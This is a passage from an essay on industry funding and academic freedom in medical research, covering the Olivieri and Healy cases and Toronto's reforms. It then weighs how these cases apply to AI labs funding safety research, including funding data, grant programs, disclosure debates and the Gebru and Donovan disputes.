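Goldbloom thought institutions should confront and resolve conflicts of interest, with a bioethicist involved from the start. The bioethicist could catch a bad contract before anyone signs it. But the ethics board's support for Olivieri did not stop Apotex or persuade the hospital to defend her. A bioethicist employed by a hospital may also find it hard to challenge the people who raise its money. CAUT's committee seems to have recognized this problem, because it wanted grievance procedures to cover bioethicists as well as clinical researchers.

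Schafer replied to all these proposals that institutions ignore such rules, and he cited a 2002 survey. It was probably the one that *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE* describes, in which researchers interviewed officials at 108 of 122 American medical schools about their contracts with trial sponsors. They scored the contracts against new standards from an international committee of medical journal editors. The contracts scored 1% for guaranteeing authors access to all the trial data and 10% for addressing how data would be collected and monitored. These scores are very low, but the interviews ran from November 2001 to January 2002, when the standards were still new and many schools had had little time to rewrite their contracts.

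Later evidence from Canada is also discouraging. *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* (Rochon, Sekeres and colleagues, 2011) surveyed researchers who ran trials there and found that few consistently followed the recommended safeguards, especially in industry-funded trials. Compliance was highest where an outside body required it. That supports Schafer's complaint about voluntary rules, but also suggests that enforcement helps. CAUT's committee had proposed strong enforcement, with public research councils funding only institutions that banned restrictive contracts.

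Few people who study the problem think disclosure is enough. Bero and Grundy want more disclosure, but they also want other action. Readers who learn of a payment know to be careful, but not how far to discount the result. Disclosure also doesn't help a scientist whose employer is worried about a donor.

### What would happen to the research

Schafer debated the ban with Turk at a conference in Ottawa in 2007. "We simply can't allow outside funding," Schafer said, according to CAUT's *Crowe Conference Looks at Threats to Integrity*. Turk thought a ban unrealistic, however desirable, because outside money makes necessary research possible. He wanted universities to turn down funders who restrict publication, and to insist that researchers have access to all the data and sole authority over its analysis.

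Olivieri's own work supports Turk's position. Canada's Medical Research Council turned down her first application for a randomized trial, and its reviewers suggested that she try its university-industry program. She got the grant once Apotex was paying part of the cost. Apotex also supplied the drug free for the long-term study in which she found the first risk. If universities had banned industry money and public funding had stayed the same, that study might have ended earlier and the risk might have taken longer to find. Schafer could reply that the council should have paid for the whole trial. That is a fair criticism of the council, but it would not have helped Olivieri in 1993.

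Schafer also made a proposal that partly meets the objection. A company that wanted to sell a new drug would have to pay an independent institute for the trial, and the institute would choose the university researchers to run it. Industry would still pay, but a company could not pick sympathetic researchers or punish a university by taking its next trial elsewhere. This proposal is milder than refusing all outside money, and more convincing. It would not fund research that no company needs to sell a drug, so Schafer also suggested special taxes on companies that profit from university discoveries. He thought public funding might save money by lowering drug costs, but he gave no estimate.

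The institute would have to be compulsory for every company. If one university refused industry money, sponsors could simply go to another. CAUT's committee feared that even stricter contracts could start a "race to the bottom", and noted that more trials were already taking place outside university hospitals, where safeguards were usually weaker. A ban that covered only universities could speed up that shift.

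Some academics also object that a ban restricts the academic freedom it is supposed to protect. When universities began refusing tobacco money, critics called the policy a gross violation of that freedom. In *Universities at Risk*, Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar of conflicts of interest, proposed a compromise in which all universities would share some standards and each could set others for itself. Academic freedom does not plausibly give researchers a right to any particular sponsor's money. But banning a sponsor because the research it funds is unpopular, rather than because its money distorts results, would be much closer to censorship.

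### What Toronto changed

In early 2001, in response to Olivieri's case, the university's medical faculty and its affiliated hospitals agreed on common principles for research contracts and stopped allowing confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks. Newspapers did not report Healy's case until that April.

CAUT was more concerned about job security. When it set up a task force on academic freedom in teaching hospitals, Turk cited the Olivieri and Healy cases as the reason. The task force explained in CAUT's *Defending Medicine* (2004) why hospital academics are unusually vulnerable. They answer to a university and a hospital with different rules, their income comes from several sources that administrators can interfere with, and many have no union agreement. The task force recommended that hospitals end appointments only for just cause, never for exercising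 academic freedom, and that independent outside arbitrators settle disputes.

Toronto adopted part of this. The University of Toronto's *Policy for Clinical Faculty* (2004), which took effect in July 2005, gives doctors with a major academic role a right to academic freedom in their hospital work. If they think a hospital has violated that right, they can go to a tribunal of colleagues from the medical faculty. The hospital must accept the tribunal's findings, but it still decides on any remedy. If it does nothing, a vice-provost and then the university's president must intercede, but neither can overrule it. According to a memo from the provost's office, the faculty association wanted the tribunal to be able to impose a remedy, but the hospitals refused because they had their own boards and finances.

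Many of the doctors seem to have been satisfied with this. In a survey for the hospitals' medical staff associations, 83% of 418 eligible respondents endorsed the proposed policies and 77% considered them an improvement. But participation was voluntary, and the associations had already been campaigning for the changes.

A chronology that the University of Toronto administration prepared in May 2004 traces the policy to a gap in its rules from 1975 and discusses Olivieri's case at length, but does not mention Healy's. In *Better governance in academic health sciences centres* (2004), Ferris, Singer and Naylor likewise credited the Olivieri affair with speeding up reforms. Naylor was the dean of medicine whom Healy had sued. The provost appointed the task force behind the policy in January 2002, while that lawsuit was pending. Healy's case may therefore have added some pressure, but there is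 no direct evidence that it did.

The new policy might not have protected Healy. It covers doctors who hold a university appointment, and he had accepted one but not yet started. Even if the tribunal had heard his complaint and ruled for him, CAMH could have refused to give him back the job. But he would have had a formal finding on whether the hospital had violated his academic freedom, which the settlement did not give him.

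## Whether the case applies to AI labs that fund safety research

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now pay for some of the academic research on how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Critics of this funding usually compare the labs to tobacco companies, not to the maker of Prozac. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes the tobacco comparison at length. It never mentions Healy, although one of the Abdallas worked at the university he had sued.

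The Abdallas' remedy is only weakly connected to Healy's case. They quote the bioethicist Daniel Goldberg in favour of sequestration, the policy that Schafer had drawn from the Healy and Olivieri cases. In *The Shadows of Sunlight* (2018), Goldberg argued that disclosure is at best ineffective and may intensify bias. He uses the same term as Schafer, but that does not prove he took the idea from him. The legal scholar Jonathan Marks, who once represented Olivieri in court, provides a clearer connection. Marks (2021), in *Beyond Disclosure*, cites both Goldberg and Schafer's paper on Healy, and the Abdallas cite another of Marks's articles. If Healy's case reached AI researchers this way, it did so as one example behind a general argument about industry money.

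### How many researchers take the money

The Abdallas checked the public CVs of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found 49 people who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Tie to a large technology company | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible share of all 49 |
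|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant or award | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The last column gives a range because the Abdallas could not establish how 16 people were funded. The low figure is the result if none of them had such a tie, and the high figure is the result if all of them did. An old internship also counts as much as a large current grant. The Abdallas acknowledged that four elite universities may not be typical and that they could not prove any company meant to influence anyone.

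Their figures give another reason for caution. Among all the AI faculty with known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received direct money from the companies, the same percentage as among those who wrote about ethics. One would expect a higher percentage among the ethics writers if the companies had been singling out possible critics, though they could still have chosen the friendlier ones.

Counting papers instead of people gives a much lower number. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences and found that industry had funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. This is a minimum, because some authors don't list their funders. It also measures something different, since a professor who took one Google grant in 2012 may have written dozens of papers without Google's money. Neither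 count gives a separate figure for AI safety research.

The best newer evidence on disclosure comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. At least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of all the articles disclosed a tie anywhere. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the industry support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

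Industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would suit a company that wanted to blame its users, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not show that industry funding had caused it.

### What the labs provide, and on what terms

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI safety and well-being, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, pointed out that the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. They expected such small studies to be inconclusive, while the company got credit for supporting science. They also objected that OpenAI was withholding its records of how people use its products, which researchers needed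 most.

The subject is close to Healy's question of whether Prozac could lead to suicide. A week before the announcement, according to Matias and Epps, OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the company was not to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT. As with Prozac, a death alone does not establish its cause, because someone who confides in a chatbot may already be in danger. Matias and Epps say that nobody can yet tell whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths. OpenAI controls the usage records that would help to answer the question.

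They think OpenAI is offering too little money, whereas Turk thought CAMH had so much company money that it couldn't risk losing it. A $100,000 grant is unlikely to make a whole department dependent on OpenAI, but it can still damage a researcher's work, because Matias and Epps have found that bereaved families refuse to talk to scientists who take money from the companies they blame.

Matias and Epps want AI companies to commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, a proposal modelled on the Human Genome Project's ethics program. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research would contribute $300 million to $500 million a year. Universities could easily come to depend on that much money, so it would matter a great deal who distributed it.

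Pooling money is one way to take that choice away from a single lab. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, supports the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers. One recipient is FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI lists the fund and several philanthropies among its principal supporters and says that diverse funding helps it stay independent. The announcement does not break the total down by funder, so readers cannot tell how much FAR.AI would lose if one funder left.

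Labs also control access to information. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list information that outsiders lack, including user logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. They write that academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication, but they cite no source for this. If they are right, some AI researchers are accepting terms much like those in Olivieri's contract with Apotex.

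### The dispute over disclosure in philosophy

Philosophers began to argue about AI industry funding in July 2026, when Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender circulated an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to declare ties to industry. About 170 people soon signed it. In *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), they wrote that technology companies were sponsoring a lot of AI ethics research through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting. They gave no figures and left open whether industry had captured the field.

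Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and says he has taken no money from the industry, agreed that authors should disclose such ties. But Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, thought the larger bias was against AI. He wrote that most work in AI ethics is negative and that journals are far more likely to publish criticism of AI than praise, so critics have career interests too. He added that chatbots have made academics' jobs harder and may lower their status. Callender replied that a small amount of funded work can still do great harm, as it did with tobacco and climate change.

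Kumar is probably right that people who build careers on finding faults in AI have a reason to keep finding them, though he offers no count of the literature. But this incentive comes from a whole profession, so no single person can withdraw it because of one lecture, whereas a company can cancel a grant. He argues more persuasively that disclosure has limits, because declaring a grant from a foundation that most readers admire will hardly make them more careful.

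He also feared that disclosure would lead to boycotts of researchers with industry ties. Callender had told another philosopher, who does contract work for an AI company, that the letter asked only for transparency but that he personally thought cutting ties was warranted in special cases such as tobacco.

AI policy has a similar problem with disclosure. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a prominent article on evidence-based regulation did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit industry affiliations.

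### The argument from Healy's case

None of these disputes concerns a researcher who lost a job, which is what Healy's case could add. The argument would go like this:

1. A research centre gets much of its money from one company.
2. Someone who works there, or is about to, has findings that could cost the company sales or expose it to lawsuits.
3. The centre's managers know that the company could stop paying.
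4. They drop that person to protect the money, although the company has asked for nothing.

CAMH's mood program relied heavily on industry money, though not necessarily on Lilly's. Healy's lecture clearly threatened a Lilly product. The Hastings Center episode showed that Lilly might withdraw funding, but Goldbloom wrote that he had not known about it. CAMH denied that it withdrew Healy's appointment to protect its funding, and nobody has proved that it did. The case therefore shows how concern about funding could lead a university to drop a critic, but it doesn't show that this has ever happened.

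The Abdallas describe another Toronto episode that better supports the third step. Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding from an annual conference at the university's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Administrators who remember an episode like that don't need a donor to tell them what might put funding at risk.

A university could easily overlook the same danger in AI. Suppose it spends $500 million a year on research, including $10 million at an AI safety centre. One lab gives the centre $6 million and gives the rest of the university nothing. The lab provides 60% of the centre's budget but only 1.2% of the university's research budget. The president could truthfully quote the lower figure, but if the lab stopped funding the centre, its director might have to dismiss 12 of 20 researchers.

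Suppose the director is about to hire someone with evidence that the lab's chatbot makes some vulnerable users worse. Even if the lab knows nothing about the hire, the director may start to notice that the candidate is abrasive or that colleagues have doubts, and may sincerely believe that these are the reasons for choosing someone else.

If the lab gives the centre free access to models, the centre could depend on it more than the centre's accounts show. If the lab also provided $2 million worth of free computing, it would supply $8 million of the centre's $12 million in resources, or two-thirds.

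The Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, offers a comparison with Healy's case. The Abdallas, one of whom the institute was funding, reported that it gets about a third of its money from industry. They thought the risk of losing that money must affect what the institute does in public, but conceded that the funding was not necessarily the reason for its silence about its funders' ethical problems.

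### Where AI labs differ from drug companies

AI labs publish a lot about the dangers of their own models. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. They also cite an Anthropic report on people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns. Kumar notes that AI companies even fund research on whether AI could threaten human survival. An academic who calls AI dangerous therefore does not necessarily threaten a lab's business.

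Whether the case applies depends on which danger the academic warns about. Kumar suggests that research on existential risk may suit the labs because it makes their technology seem immensely powerful. Criminals get much of the blame in reports of misuse. Evidence that a product harms its ordinary customers is more awkward, because those customers can sue. Healy made this kind of claim about Prozac, so the closest match in AI would be a researcher who linked a chatbot to suicides, rather than one who warned about future superintelligence.

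Labs publish less about harms of that sort. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in AI products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. But the figure for six leading universities was only 6%, so commercial self-interest cannot fully explain the low share. Academics may avoid these subjects partly because they cannot get the data.

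Selective funding could have a similar effect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can support researchers whose questions already suit it, without interfering in their work or suppressing any findings. These researchers publish more, win promotion and train students, while others struggle for money. A university hiring in such a field might never have to reject a candidate like Healy, because few people like him would get far enough to apply.

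A lab's willingness to fund critics is also weak evidence that it will accept whatever they find. According to Healy, Lilly had once wanted him as a consultant. In the best-known AI conflict of this kind, Google told its own researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, saying it fell short on quality. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Kirkham (2022) argued in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that Google had taken over a judgement that belonged to peer reviewers. Some conferences stopped accepting Google's money.

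AI researchers are in a worse position than Healy was because some of their work requires access that only a lab can grant. Healy could give sertraline to healthy volunteers without the manufacturer's help because doctors could already prescribe it. AI researchers can likewise question a public chatbot or download a publicly released model, but they need a lab's permission to study its users' conversations or test an unreleased system. A lab could withdraw that permission without cancelling any grant, and a list of funders would not show the change. Olivieri's position was closer to theirs because she relied on Apotex for the drug as well as the money.

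Replacing lab grants with philanthropic ones does not always free a researcher from funders with a financial interest in AI. Anthropic announced its first major funding round in May 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz finances Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt finances Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI lists all three philanthropies as principal supporters. This does not show that any of the three investors has favoured Anthropic in making grants, and some people invest in a lab because they are worried about safety.

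### Joan Donovan and Harvard

Joan Donovan's dispute with Harvard is the closest recent parallel to Healy's, though it concerns a social media company. In December 2023 Donovan alleged that the Harvard Kennedy School had ended her research project on online misinformation to protect its relationship with Meta, which owns Facebook. She made the allegation in a declaration sent to Harvard and to state and federal authorities. She said the pressure had begun in autumn 2021, after she obtained internal Facebook documents and planned to publish them. In December 2021 the philanthropy of Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, announced a $500 million gift for an AI institute at Harvard.

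Harvard said the allegations of unfair treatment and donor interference were false. It said that only faculty members could lead research projects, that Donovan was a staff member, and that the school had tried and failed to find a new faculty leader. It also said it had not fired her. The philanthropy said it had played no part in her departure. Harvard researchers later opened an archive of the Facebook documents, which is some evidence that the university was not trying to hide them.

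Donovan, like Healy, inferred a motive largely from timing and money. The gift went to another part of Harvard, so her claim holds only if a donor's importance to the whole university affected a decision in her school. Harvard's explanation is easier to check than CAMH's "not a good fit", because an investigator could ask whether the rule existed, whether the school applied it to others, and how hard it searched for a new leader. Even if the answers favoured Harvard, the rule would have left a prominent researcher without a secure post. The declaration and the denial are each one side's account, and neither establishes why the project ended.

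### Safeguards and what they would miss

A protected post would have helped Donovan more than any disclosure rule. To help someone in Healy's position, the protection would have to begin when a candidate accepts an offer, not on the first day of work. It would still not protect people whom a nervous director never shortlists. They may outnumber those who lose an offer as Healy did, but they rarely find out why they were passed over.

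Mixed funding makes each funder less important, provided the funders want different things. Healy's claims covered a whole class of drugs, so they could have offended several companies at once. An AI centre sponsored by five labs might be no better protected from pressure than a centre with one sponsor if all five opposed the same regulation. Money from a public research council would give it more protection. Universities should also publish each centre's funding by source.

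Kirkham would go further and impose a heavy charge on industry grants to pay for research that companies are unlikely to support. In the hypothetical example, a 25% charge on the lab's $6 million would raise $1.5 million for such work. But the researchers who received this money would also have a reason to keep the lab happy.

Publishing the contracts would show whether a lab chooses the projects, sees drafts or can block a paper, and would expose terms like those Apotex obtained. It would have revealed nothing about Healy's case if administrators were simply afraid of losing a donor, because that fear would not have appeared in any contract.

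Guaranteed access would address the problem most distinctive of AI, which is that labs can reserve access to their systems for researchers they like. Kirkham wants an independent body to decide, on merit, which academics may study a company's systems, with safeguards for trade secrets and personal data. He also wants journals and conferences to reject work based on access that was not fairly available. This seems too strict, because it could suppress useful evidence of harm that only a lab's chosen partners were able to collect. A right to study the models also would not pay anyone's salary, so a dean would have as much reason as before to fear losing a gift.

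A simpler rule would fit Healy's case more closely. It could require anyone who withdraws an accepted offer to record the reasons at the time, name everyone they consulted, and defend the decision before an outside arbitrator who could reverse it. Administrators could still give a false reason, but they would have to give it before they knew what the other witnesses would say.
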